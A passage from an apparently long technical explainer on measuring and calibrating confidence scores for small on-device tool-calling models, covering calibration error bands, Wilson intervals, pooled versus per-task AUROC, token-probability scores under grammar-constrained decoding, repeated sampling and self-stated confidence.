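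Research papers often summarise the curve by the area under it. Traub and colleagues object that this gives too much weight to errors with high scores. A wrong call near the top of the ranking raises the error rate at nearly every threshold, especially at low coverage, where few calls are accepted. They suggest dividing the number of accepted wrong calls by all requests instead of by accepted calls. At the thresholds in the table, this gives a 31%, 16%, 8% and 3% chance that a request will end in a wrong action. When they used this version to compare 13 confidence scores for classifiers, the ranking of the scores changed substantially on five of six datasets.

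### Bands when the scores pile up at the ends

The ECE depends on how the developer draws the bands, especially when most scores are near 0 or 1. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six large models to rate their own confidence from 0 to 100. Three values accounted for 78% to 92% of each model's replies. For one of the models, LLaMA-4-Maverick, ten bands of equal width gave an ECE of 0.115 on a test of general knowledge. For the same answers and scores, twenty bands of equal width gave 0.145, and ten bands with equal numbers of answers (equal-mass bands) gave 0.078.

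With wide bands, the ECE can understate miscalibration because overconfidence and underconfidence in the same band cancel out. Merging bands can therefore only lower the ECE or leave it unchanged. For the 200 calls, it is 0.229 with four bands, 0.209 with two and 0.193 with one. With narrow bands, the ECE can overstate miscalibration because each band contains few calls, so chance alone can create a gap between score and accuracy. If ten calls all have a score of 0.50 and each has a 50% chance of being right, the band's accuracy will still differ from its score by 12 points on average.

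*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that equal-mass bands consistently gave less biased estimates than equal-width bands on simulated data modelled on image classifiers. The equal-width bands put most outputs in the top band. Equal-mass bands are therefore a sensible default for estimating overall calibration error, but not for studying near-zero scores. If only 4% of outputs score below 0.1, the lowest of ten equal-mass bands still holds 10% of outputs, so most of the outputs in it score above 0.1.

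For low scores, it's better to choose the bands in advance. Michael and colleagues used ten bands of equal width and an extra one for scores of exactly 1. A developer testing Needle has reason to add one for scores of exactly 0, since a user of the public demo received a reasonable call with that score. Zeros might come from rounding or a special case in the engine, and their accuracy may differ from that of scores such as 0.04. Smoothed versions of the ECE, such as the SmoothECE measure that *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* uses, need no bands. They remove an arbitrary choice from the overall figure, but the developer still has to count the low-scoring calls.

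### An interval for the lowest band

In the example, 30 of the 60 calls in the lowest band are right. Another 60 calls from the same product would probably give a somewhat different number, so the 50% needs an interval around it. The textbook method assumes that the error in an average follows a bell curve, which works for thousands of outputs but not for dozens. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested this method on simulated data and found that even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The paper also applied it to a real tool-use benchmark with 20 questions, where some intervals extended past 100% and others had zero width.

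Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, among others. With p as the observed share right, n as the number of calls, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² )

For 30 right out of 60, the centre is 0.50 and the half-width is 0.123, so the interval runs from 38% to 62%. In Python, `scipy.stats.binomtest(30, 60).proportion_ci(method="wilson")` gives the same result. Because the interval includes 50%, a call with a near-zero score could be a little more or a little less likely to be right than wrong. But the score can't be read literally as the probability that the call is right, because even the bottom of the interval is more than ten times 0.03.

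Bands with fewer calls allow much weaker conclusions. If the lowest band has only 20 calls and 10 are right, the interval runs from 30% to 70%. If none are right, the textbook method gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies certainty, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 16%. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, built a statistics package that does not report results for fewer than 15 items. Arawjo also warns against using the bootstrap, a popular method that estimates the spread by repeatedly resampling the data, on small samples. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many calls. With 120 right out of 240, the interval runs from 44% to 56%.

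All these intervals assume that the calls are independent. Sixty calls from 20 requests, each worded three ways, contain less information than 60 unrelated calls, so the true interval is wider. The simplest fix is to compute the interval from one call per request.

### One average over several tools

The 60 low-scoring calls could consist of 30 calls to `set_lights`, of which 25 are right, and 30 calls to `lock_door`, of which 5 are right. Together they are 50% right, but accuracy is 83% for `set_lights` (interval 66% to 93%) and 17% for `lock_door` (interval 7% to 34%). A developer who saw only the combined figure might ask the user to confirm every low-scoring call, even though most of the `set_lights` calls could run without confirmation and most of the `lock_door` calls are wrong.

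Michael and colleagues found a similar pattern in 11 large models. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles and mostly underconfident on the easier science and reading questions. On average, they gave their preferred answer an 88% chance of being right, and 79% of those answers were right, so the averages show moderate overconfidence but not the underconfidence on easier questions.

Easy refusals can also make a bad confidence score look better. Adding 200 refusals to the example, each with a score of 0.95 and 190 of them correct, lowers the ECE from 0.229 to 0.115 and raises the banded AUROC from 0.71 to 0.78. The calls and their scores are unchanged, and half of the calls with near-zero scores are still correct.

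The AUROC is especially misleading on a mixture, because it compares outputs from different tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, split it into two parts:

pooled AUROC = w × (AUROC for pairs from the same task) + (1 − w) × (AUROC for pairs from different tasks)

Here w is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both outputs come from the same task. In the paper's example, a model attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that scores every attempt with its task's failure rate has a pooled AUROC of 0.900, but within each task all its scores tie, so the AUROC is 0.500. In the paper's main datasets, w was below 0.07%, so almost the entire AUROC came from comparing different tasks. On one of these datasets, a predictor reached 0.945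 using only how often each model failed each task, with no information about the attempt being scored.

Scores based on the model's own token probabilities show the same gap. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), one such score had an AUROC of 0.80 on pairs of answers to different questions and 0.58 on pairs of answers to the same question. The AUROC over all pairs was also 0.80, because about 99% of the pairs were from different questions.

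Pooling calls from different tools can also make a score look worse than it is. Suppose correct light calls score 0.9 and wrong ones 0.6, while correct lock calls score 0.4 and wrong ones 0.1. The AUROC for each tool is 1.0. With ten calls of each kind, the pooled AUROC is only 0.75, because every correct lock call scores below every wrong light call. Separate thresholds for the two tools would catch every error without flagging any correct calls, which no single threshold can do.

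The choice between pooling and averaging can change which confidence score appears best. Ghinassi, La and Ong (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, tested several scores on four groups of questions involving sound and images. With one model, asking it to judge its own answer gave a pooled AUROC of 0.698, compared with 0.650 for the score they proposed. Averaged over the four groups, their score was slightly higher, at 0.660 compared with 0.656. An average can also hide poor results on one group. In one run with a different model, the proposed score averaged 0.61 but ranged from 0.71 on images to 0.47 on audio, slightly worse than guessing.

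Differences between tasks still help in deciding which requests to escalate. If the model is bad at locks, lock requests should go elsewhere, and a low score on every lock call supports that decision. But a developer could make the same decision from a short table of each tool's accuracy, without a confidence score. To check whether the score adds anything more, the developer can measure each tool's accuracy on the calibration set, use that number as the score for every call to the tool in the test set, and compute the AUROC. If the engine's confidence doesn't achieve a higher AUROC, it adds little beyond the name of the function, which the software can already read in the call.

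## Scores computed from token probabilities or repeated samples

The confidence scores that take the least computation reuse the probabilities that the model computed while it wrote the call. Running the model several times on the same request and counting how often the outputs agree takes more computation. Neither method needs training or labelled data, so a developer can try both on any open model. But both measure how likely the model is to produce its output, so a wrong call can still get a high score.

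### Combining the token probabilities

For a call of L tokens, the model assigns probabilities p₁ to p_L, each computed from the request and the tokens before it. The negative log-likelihood of a token with probability p is −ln p, which is 0 for a probability of 1, about 0.05 for 0.95 and about 3 for 0.05. Developers usually combine these values into an uncertainty score in one of three ways, and the formula e^(−uncertainty) converts that score into a confidence between 0 and 1.

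| Combination | Uncertainty of the call | Matching confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | All the values of −ln p added up | The product of the token probabilities (the sequence probability) |
| Mean | The sum divided by L | The geometric mean of the token probabilities |
| Maximum | The largest single value | The lowest token probability in the call |

*Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) treats the product of the token probabilities as a language model's built-in confidence in its output and cites several studies that found this confidence poorly calibrated.

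The three combinations can give very different numbers for the same call. In the next table, each call has 25 tokens. The grammar forces 15 of them, such as brackets and field names, and each counts as probability 1. The model chooses the other ten.

| The ten free tokens | Product | Mean over 25 tokens | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Nine at 1.00, one at 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
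| Nine at 1.00, one at 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.05 |

One unlikely token barely lowers the mean. In the last row, the model gave only 5% to one of its choices, perhaps the brightness, and the mean is still 0.89. Over the ten free tokens alone, the mean would be 0.74, so including the forced tokens hides much of the uncertainty. Averaged scores can also be badly overconfident in free text. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B got 35% of a set of hard arithmetic problems right, while the averaged score had an expected calibration error of 0.457.

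The product drops sharply when one token has a low probability, but it also falls as the call gets longer. If the user asks for lights and music in one request and the model has to choose 20 tokens at 0.95 each, the product is 0.36. With 45 such tokens, it is just below 0.1, even though each token still has a probability of 0.95. Part of this fall is justified, since a longer call has more places to go wrong. If every token probability were accurate and only one string counted as right, the product would equal the probability that the call is right. It is too low when other strings would also have been right.

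All three combinations use only the tokens that the model wrote. Token entropy also takes in the alternatives at each step:

H = −Σ p(v) × ln p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

If the model gives the chosen token a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 when a single alternative has the other 0.5 and 2.65 when 50 alternatives share it evenly. The negative log-likelihood of the chosen token is 0.69 in both cases. The usual score for a call is the average entropy of its tokens. This average can't be read directly as a probability of being right, so a developer can use it to rank calls but must convert it to a probability before checking its calibration.

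### Before and after the grammar

Grammar-constrained decoding changes the probabilities as well as the text. When the engine rules out illegal tokens, it rescales the legal ones so that they add up to 1 again. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, use the term "feasible mass" for the total probability of the legal tokens, which gives a simple rule:

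probability after masking = probability before masking / feasible mass

If each function name is a single token, a model given "turn on the tv" might assign a probability of 0.02 to `lock_door` and 0.025 to all the legal tokens together, including `lock_door`. The call would score 0.02 before masking and 0.02 / 0.025 = 0.80 after it. The 0.80 compares `lock_door` only with the other legal tokens and leaves out the 97.5% of probability that the model put on tokens the grammar forbids.

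The meaning of a low score before masking depends on what the forbidden tokens were. If they began a sentence such as "I can't control the TV", the 0.02 is a useful warning, and masking has removed it. But a general chat model might have been about to write "Ok" before a correct call. In a worked example from Reddy and colleagues, most of the probability at the opening brace is on such conversational openings, and the feasible mass stays below 0.53 throughout. These reductions multiply over a whole call. Three formatting tokens with a feasible mass of 0.1 each cut the product before masking to a thousandth of its value after masking, however well the model can interpret the request. A near-zero score computed before masking may therefore reflect the format. A model trained only on tool calls, like Needle, has probably learned the format well enough to make this rarer.

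Forcing the format can also push the model towards a wrong answer. In an example from Reddy and colleagues, a model solving 3(2x − 1) = 81 under constrained decoding answered 27, the value of 2x − 1 rather than x, and gave the answer token a probability of 0.46. When the model wrote an unconstrained draft first and then filled in the JSON, it gave the right answer, 14, a probability of nearly 1. On a benchmark of maths word problems, the same method raised a 1-billion-parameter model's score from 15.2% to 39.0%.

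Masking one token at a time also distorts the probabilities, as *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) shows with strings of five binary digits. The grammar permits 17 of the 32 strings, namely 00000 and the 16 that start with 1. If a model gives all 32 strings the same probability, each legal string should have a probability of 1/17 after the illegal ones are removed. With masking, 00000 gets 1/2 because the model starts with 0 half the time and the grammar then allows only zeros.

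The same thing can happen with function names. Suppose the model gives "lock" and "set" a probability of 0.5 each as the start of a name, and `lock_door` is the only declared tool that starts with "lock". After "lock", the model gives 0.98 to "_tv", although no `lock_tv` tool exists, and 0.02 to "_door". The grammar forces "_door", so the name scores 0.5 after masking, but only 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 before it. If the model always completes "set" legally, the true share of `lock_door` among legal names is 0.01 / 0.51, or about 0.02. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) explains that getting this share right would require weighting each candidate token by the probability that the model goes on to finish a legal output from there.

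When the tool list is short, the engine can get the right share of probability for each function name by scoring every complete name. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, tested a similar method on BFCL without a grammar. They compared two scores for detecting wrong calls: the log-probability of the name the model wrote, and the margin between the two highest-scoring names on the list.

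| Model | Wrong calls | AUROC, written name only | AUROC, margin between names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 19 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The individual figures are rough because there were so few errors. On Gemma 3 12B, the interval for the written name's score runs from 0.42 to 0.85. The margin still did better than the written name's score on all three models, and on Gemma 3 4B the written name's score was no better than guessing. Scoring every name took more than twice as long as processing the prompt. It should take less time on Needle's engine, which puts at most five tools in the model's input.

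### Forced tokens and logged probabilities

A token that the grammar forces adds no information about whether the call is right. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) measures in bits how much freedom a grammar leaves. A fixed string has zero free bits, and a choice between true and false has one. Unconstrained text approaches log₂ of the vocabulary size for each token, which would be 13 bits with Needle 3's 8,192 tokens. This measure describes the grammar, not the model's confidence, but it shows which positions can be informative. In a call with one Boolean argument and a lot of punctuation, nearly all the doubt has to appear in the function name and the Boolean value.

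Forced tokens have probability 1 after masking, so they don't change the product, but they raise the mean, as in the 25-token example. A developer should therefore leave them out of any average.

Before using logged probabilities, a developer has to find out whether they come from before or after the grammar mask is applied. An answer in the vLLM forum thread *How to get probs directly* describes the log-probabilities in version 1 of vLLM, a popular server engine, as the model's raw output before any post-processing. According to AWS, standard vLLM applies the grammar after the model computes its raw scores and before the sampler picks a token. Together, these accounts suggest that vLLM logs probabilities from before masking. In AWS's version for its Neuron chips, structured outputs follow a path on which the chip returns only the chosen tokens, so the raw scores aren't available outside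 the chip.

The logged probability of a colon after a field name, where the grammar allows nothing else, can show whether the engine logs before or after masking. If it is exactly 1 in every response, the engine probably logs after masking. Values such as 0.9993 suggest that it logs before masking. Recording both the score after masking and the feasible mass is useful where possible, because the `lock_door` example had a high score after masking but a tiny feasible mass at the function name.

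### Right calls that share their probability

A model can give high probability to one reading of the user's request but split that probability among several ways of writing the answer. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) described this problem for multiple-choice questions. "Computer" and "PC" can mean the same thing, but a model has to divide a fixed amount of probability between them, so each word gets a lower probability than the meaning they share.

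Suppose a model assigns the room argument probabilities of 0.45 for "living room", 0.25 for "lounge", 0.20 for "front room" and 0.05 for "kitchen", with the rest spread over other values. Any of the first three would dim the right lights, so the total probability of a correct value is 0.90. The engine writes "living room", and the score is 0.45. If a call has three arguments like this one, the product of their scores is 0.09, although the chance that all three values are acceptable is 0.73.

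*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the loss as the probability of all the equivalent strings minus the probability of the listed one, summed over the answer choices. Here the loss for "living room" is 0.45. The paper also shows that such a split can't change the model's choice when all the unlisted strings together have less probability than the gap between the top two choices. With only two choices, this condition holds only if the top choice has more than half of all the probability, so it can't hold when the score is near zero. Even when the split doesn't change the choice, it still lowers the score.

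Fixed options in the schema reduce the problem. If the only permitted rooms are "living room" and "kitchen", the grammar removes the other spellings, and "living room" scores 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90. Masking makes the score more accurate here because the forbidden tokens were other names for the same room. In the `lock_door` example, they meant something other than a door lock, so masking them hid a warning.

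Another remedy is to add up the probabilities of tokens with similar meanings. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for questions with short answers. On one of the paper's datasets, the AUROC for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 rose from 0.785 with plain probability to 0.817. On a device, a method like this would need care with numbers and names, since "30" and "40" are close in meaning, but setting the brightness to 40 is wrong if the user asked for 30.

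### Agreement among repeated samples

Running the model several times is a more direct way to handle different spellings of the same answer, because software can group the outputs that do the same thing. The engine has to draw tokens at random, or every run would be identical. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. At 0, the engine always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. At 1, it follows the model's own probabilities, and above 1, rare tokens come up more often.

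Suppose ten samples for "dim the living room to 30" contain seven calls with a brightness of 30, two with a brightness of 3 and one refusal. The simplest score, self-consistency, is the share of the largest group, here 0.7. Discrete semantic entropy uses all the groups. With c as the share of samples in each,

entropy = −Σ c × ln c = 0.80

Discrete semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and uses the number of answers in each group. With ten samples, it is 0 if all ten agree and 2.30 if all ten differ. Standard semantic entropy weights each group by the probabilities of its sequences rather than by the number of answers in it. Predictive entropy skips the grouping and averages the negative log-likelihoods of the samples, so differences in wording can raise the entropy even when the meaning is the same.

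The rule for grouping samples matters as much as the formula. Software can group them by the syntax-tree rule or by exact text. Exact-text grouping separates calls that differ only in argument order.

Small numbers of samples also make low scores hard to interpret. A developer could score the returned call by the share of ten samples that match it. If the model gives that call a probability of 20%, there is about a one in nine chance that none of the samples will match and the score will be 0. A score of 0 therefore doesn't show that the model gives the call a probability near zero.

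### Eight models on BFCL

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger et al., April 2026, revised in November) is the most thorough test of these scores on tool calls. It covers eight general models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families. The requests came from BFCL: 400 offer one function and need one call ("simple"), 200 offer several functions to choose from ("multiple"), 200 need several calls ("parallel"), and 200 offer several functions and need several calls. Another 240 offer one function that can't do the job, so any call is wrong.

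Each model answered each request once with greedy decoding and ten times at temperature 1. The greedy answer counted as correct if its syntax tree matched the reference's. No grammar constrained the output, and Ye and colleagues excluded the 3.4% of answers that didn't parse. The table gives the mean AUROC over the eight models. Semantic entropy here uses exact matching. In the "Self-check" column, the model judges whether its answer is true, given a prompt that contains the answer and the ten samples.

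| Requests | Product | Mean | Lowest token | Semantic entropy | Self-check | Length alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Multiple | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Parallel | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Parallel and multiple | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| All answerable requests | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
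| Simple plus irrelevant | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| All plus irrelevant | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.49 |

The product is the best score in every row but one. It needs one run of the model, while semantic entropy and the self-check need ten more. An AUROC of 0.76 means a wrong call still scores higher than a right one about a quarter of the time.

Part of the product's lead on the mixed set may come from length. On all the answerable requests combined, length alone reaches an AUROC of 0.61, probably because requests for several calls produce longer answers and more errors. The mean removes the effect of length, and its AUROC on that set drops to 0.71, below its result on any single task. When irrelevant requests are included, length does no better than guessing and the mean nearly matches the product. A product that scores well on a mixed set may therefore do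 so partly because it reflects the number of calls in the output, which a developer can count without any probabilities.

The product's lead over sampling is also less secure than it looks in the table. Grouping the samples by syntax tree improves semantic entropy's result from 0.72 to 0.74 on all the answerable requests, and sampling at a temperature of 1.5 adds another 0.04. The November revision compares the scores model by model. On the answerable requests, the product's median lead over semantic entropy with syntax-tree grouping was 0.021, a difference that chance could easily produce with eight models (p = 0.31). On the simple and irrelevant requests together, the median lead was 0.061, and the product was ahead on every model. Drawing ten samples therefore has little benefit on answerable requests and works worse than a single run on irrelevant ones.

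One example shows why sampling adds so little. Qwen2.5-7B had to look up the value of two sculptures by Auguste Rodin, and it added `year=1882` to the second call, although the function has no such argument. The model gave nearly all its tokens a probability close to 1. The ten samples differed only in a quotation mark, so they formed a single group and the semantic entropy was low. Across the eight models, the average token probability was 0.97 on tool calls and 0.71 on open questions, and the samples formed an average of 3.4 groups on tool calls and 6.4 on open questions. When token probabilities are this high, the model repeats the same mistake in sample after sample. The product of the token probabilities can still be slightly lower because of a small drop at the token where the mistake happened.

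### Calibration and the tokens that matter

In this test, the mean is largely overconfident because it is near 0.97 while accuracy is below 90%. It has the worst calibration of the scores that Ye and colleagues could check. The product is underconfident. The lowest token probability comes closest to the observed accuracy, with a smoothed calibration error of 0.075 on all the answerable requests, compared with 0.147 for the product.

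Ye and colleagues also tried counting only the tokens that can make a call right or wrong: whether to call anything, which function, which arguments, which values, and where to stop. A short set of rules selects these tokens and drops those that the format requires. For Ministral, the rules keep 54% of the tokens. The calibration error falls from 0.147 to 0.091 for the product of the token probabilities, and from 0.075 to 0.053 for the lowest token probability.

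The effect on ranking is doubtful. The average AUROC of the product on all answerable requests rises from 0.76 to 0.78, but the median change across the eight models is zero, and none of the ten sets of requests shows a significant improvement. In the revised version, Ye and colleagues say the method takes little compute, does no harm and is mainly useful for calibration. An engine that skips forced tokens, as Needle's does, already gets some of this benefit without extra rules.

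Ye and colleagues report accuracy before and after removing the 30% of calls that rank lowest by the product over meaningful tokens. The last column shows the accuracy of the removed calls, estimated from those two figures. The estimates could be off by about three points because the published figures are rounded.

| Requests | Accuracy, all calls | Accuracy, top 70% | Accuracy, lowest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
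| Simple | just under 92% | 96% | 82% |
| Multiple | 90% | 95% | 78% |
| Parallel | 84% | 90% | 70% |
| Parallel and multiple | 79% | 86% | 63% |
| Simple plus irrelevant | 75% | 85% | 52% |
| All plus irrelevant | 80% | 90% | 57% |

In every row, most of the lowest-scoring 30% of calls were right, or about half where the mix included requests that no function could serve. Errors were more common in this group than among higher-scoring calls, but a developer who rejected the whole group would discard more good calls than bad ones. Accuracy could be lower for calls scoring below 0.1. On the hardest answerable task, about 7% of the highest-scoring tenth of calls were still wrong.

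For deciding which calls to escalate, how well a score ranks the most doubtful calls matters more than its AUROC over all calls. Ye and colleagues measure this by removing up to 30% of the calls, most doubtful first, and calculating how much of the best possible reduction in errors the score achieves, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. On all the answerable requests, the product of token probabilities reaches 0.40, semantic entropy with syntax-tree grouping 0.43, and the product over meaningful tokens 0.44. Sampling does slightly better than the plain product, but the product does at least as well once the formatting tokens are left out.

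### Confident calls to the wrong tool

The product of token probabilities did less well in *T-Lens* (Malagnino, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 14 configurations of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on BFCL and considered only whether the model should have made a call at all. The product had an AUROC of 0.685, compared with 0.800 for mean token entropy. With each threshold set to block 5% of the needed calls, the product stopped 21% of the inappropriate calls and entropy stopped 35%.

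Two differences in method explain at least part of the gap with the 0.81 in Ye and colleagues' test. Malagnino and colleagues count a needed call with a wrong argument as a call that should go through. If the product is low because the model gave that argument a low probability, their test counts the low score as a false alarm, while Ye and colleagues' test counts it as a success. Their entropy score also includes the model's written reasoning, which eight of the 14 configurations produced, whereas the product covers only the answer. The comparison therefore doesn't show that entropy is better than the product when both are computed over the same tokens.

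The errors in this study are much like locking a door when someone asks for the television, because the model calls a tool that doesn't fit the request. Given a request for the area of a triangle and only a body-mass-index calculator, Gemma 3 4B called the calculator and passed the triangle's height as a person's height. Token entropy didn't flag the call. On two other benchmarks, where the tools also didn't fit some requests, entropy stopped only 15% and 7% of the inappropriate calls at the same threshold. A model can be confident about a call's arguments even when it has chosen the wrong tool, which is a reason to examine its hidden state as well as its token probabilities.

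### What carries over to a model of 45 million parameters

Needle 2 is about a ninth the size of a 400-million-parameter model and an eleventh the size of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model that Ye and colleagues tested. Qwen2.5-0.5B learned the format despite its size, and its answers parsed for 983 of the 1,000 answerable requests. But it rarely refused when it should have, making a call on 215 of the 240 irrelevant requests, compared with 37 for Qwen3-4B and 59 for Qwen2.5-7B. The product still ranked its simple and irrelevant requests better than semantic entropy did, as it did for the other seven models.

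Malagnino and colleagues provide some evidence that the signal persists in small models. With thresholds aimed at blocking 5% of needed calls, entropy stopped 34% of inappropriate calls on Gemma 3 1B and 43% and 57% on the two configurations of Qwen3 1.7B. The average over all 14 configurations was 41%.

It is therefore reasonable to expect that the token probabilities of a much smaller model would also rank calls better than chance. Ye and colleagues expect their results to carry over to other tool-calling settings because the restricted format leaves only a few uncertain tokens, and that reason doesn't depend on size. The actual numbers are much less likely to carry over, for several reasons:

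- The tested models wrote without a grammar. Needle's would have made `year=1882` impossible, so some of the errors that the product detected can't occur there. The errors that remain could be harder to detect.
- They were right on 79% to 92% of the answerable requests, far more often than Needle 2 on Mobile Actions or DroidCall. Even with the same AUROC, a low score from Needle 2 would be a stronger sign of an error.
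- The test scored only outputs that contained a call, so it has no results on how to score Needle's empty lists.
- Needle's coarse weights and narrow training could change how sure the model is of its tokens, in a direction that nobody can predict from larger general models.

Even for one model, a threshold set on one group of requests may block more of the needed calls on another. Malagnino and colleagues set thresholds to block 5% of the needed calls on expert-written BFCL requests. On requests from real users, the same threshold for the product blocked 10.5% of the needed calls.

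### The cost of ten samples on a device

Ye and colleagues needed about 40 minutes on four server GPUs to generate the greedy answers for all eight models, and three hours to generate the ten samples. The samples took about four and a half times as long for ten times as many outputs, probably because a server can process many outputs together. A phone or a thermostat has less capacity to do this.

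Needle 2's example response shows speeds of 4,300 tokens per second for input and 850 for output. At those speeds, a 500-token prompt and a 25-token call take about 0.15 seconds. Ten more samples raise the total to about 0.44 seconds if the engine processes the prompt once and reuses the result, or about 1.6 seconds if it reprocesses the prompt each time. On a Raspberry Pi 5, where a single refusal took 92 milliseconds, eleven such runs would take about a second. A user might accept these delays for a light switch, but the extra samples also use battery on every request, including those the model gets right the first time.

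The computation used for repeated sampling could run a larger model instead. Ten samples from a 45-million-parameter model take roughly as much computation as two answers from the 230-million-parameter LFM2.5, which beat Needle 2 on Mobile Actions but not on DroidCall. LFM2.5 needs far more memory, about 460 megabytes at 16 bits per weight, so this option only works on devices with that much available.

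The product takes almost no extra computation, since the model has already computed the probabilities, and in the one broad test on tool calls it ranked answers at least as well as ten samples did. If an engine exposes token probabilities, it makes sense to start with the product over the free tokens and log the lowest token probability beside it. Needle's response doesn't include token probabilities, only the `confidence` value that Cactus computes partly from them. Sampling makes more sense where software has access only to the finished calls, or for a few high-risk tools, such as a door lock, where a mistake would be worse than a second's delay.

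## Confidence that the model states about itself

Developers who can't read token probabilities often ask the model for a number instead. They add a `confidence` field, from 0 to 1, to the output schema, and the model fills it in with the other fields. This stated confidence is text, and the model generates its digits the same way it generates the digits of a brightness level. Needle's response also has a `confidence` field, but Cactus's engine calculates that number.

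### Habits of writing numbers

Models learn from text in which people write that they are 90% sure, but that text seldom records how often those people were right. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) gives this as the reason a model's stated confidence is only weakly related to whether its answer is correct. Extra training can strengthen this relationship, but without it, the stated number may mostly reflect which numbers people tend to write.

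Changing the scale makes these habits easy to see. Dai and Wang told six large models to rate their confidence from 0 to 73. Multiples of five made up between 71% and 83% of the ratings, but they are only 20% of the permitted values. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 68% of its answers at 100, and 79% of those were right. A scale from 0 to 20 worked slightly better than 0 to 100 for all six models and for a seventh with 8 billion parameters.

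Smaller models can be even more repetitive in the confidence they state. For *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven models 524 trivia questions and requested a percentage after each answer. On average, 92% of the percentages were 95 or higher, and two models never went below 50. The AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.68. The smallest model had the lowest AUROC, and its 3 billion parameters still make it 67 times the size of Needle 2. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) reports that below 2 billion parameters, stated confidence is about as good as chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

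Asking for confidence can also make the answer less accurate. Cacioli tried replacing the percentage with ten labels, from "no chance" to "almost certain". Accuracy fell below 5% for five models that had answered 59% to 76% of the questions correctly. This prompt may have caused the drop, but a developer who adds a confidence field should measure the accuracy of the calls with and without it.

### What the grammar can guarantee

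Grammar-constrained decoding can ensure that the field contains a number from 0 to 1. When Dai and Wang asked for ratings from 3 to 38, as many as 21% of one model's replies fell clearly outside the range. A grammar would have replaced each of those with a permitted number, but it does not check whether the answer is right.

The grammar can even create a misleading score. Suppose the schema asks for a number from 0 to 1, but the model is about to write 95 because its training data contained more percentages than decimals. The grammar rules out 9 as the first digit and leaves only 0 and 1. If the model gives 0 a probability of 0.02 and 1 a probability of 0.01, the engine writes 0. The next token may be a decimal point, which could lead to 0.95. If the number ends at 0 instead, the software receives a confidence of 0, even though the model would have written 95 without the grammar.

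A developer could add a required `confidence` argument to Needle's `set_lights` function and always get a legal value back. But Needle learned to take arguments from the request, and the only number in "dim the living room to 30" is the brightness, so the model could easily write 0.3 as its confidence.

### Before or after the call

A language model writes from left to right, so the position of the field determines what the number can depend on. *CALIBER* (2026) treats the two positions as estimates of different things:

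confidence first = P(the model will get this request right | request)

confidence last = P(this answer is right | request, reasoning, answer)

If someone says "turn on the tv" and the only tool is `lock_door`, a confidence score written before the call can reflect only the request and the tool list, while one written after it can also reflect that the call locks a door. A score written first could also change the call, because it becomes part of the text from which the model writes the call.

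*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) compared confidence stated before and after the answer on factual, mathematical and logical questions. Confidence stated after the answer was better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones in nearly every setting, though usually by a modest margin. The gains were largest in mathematics. The open models had about 7 to 32 billion parameters, at least 150 times as many as Needle 2. Even so, the AUROC of their confidence before answering was only 0.56 to 0.61.

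Advance estimates can also be far too high. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked models to predict their success before starting command-line tasks. Two models with 9 billion parameters, 200 times the size of Needle 2, overestimated their success by 22 to 41 percentage points. The much larger GLM-5.2 overestimated by 13 to 15 points. One of the 9-billion-parameter models, Qwen3.5-9B, estimated an 88% chance of success on one task and then failed all 32 attempts. On the easier of the two benchmarks, its Brier score was about 0.40, worse than the 0.24 it would have scored by predicting its average success rate of 42% for every task.

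Putting the confidence field last also has a drawback. Nguyen (2026), in *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs*, cites earlier research in which models became overconfident when they could see their own previous answer. Putting the field last is still the better default for tool calls. If it came first, an engine could stop before writing a doubtful call, but that would save only about 0.03 seconds on a 25-token call at Needle 2's example speed.

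### Grading student work with a confidence field

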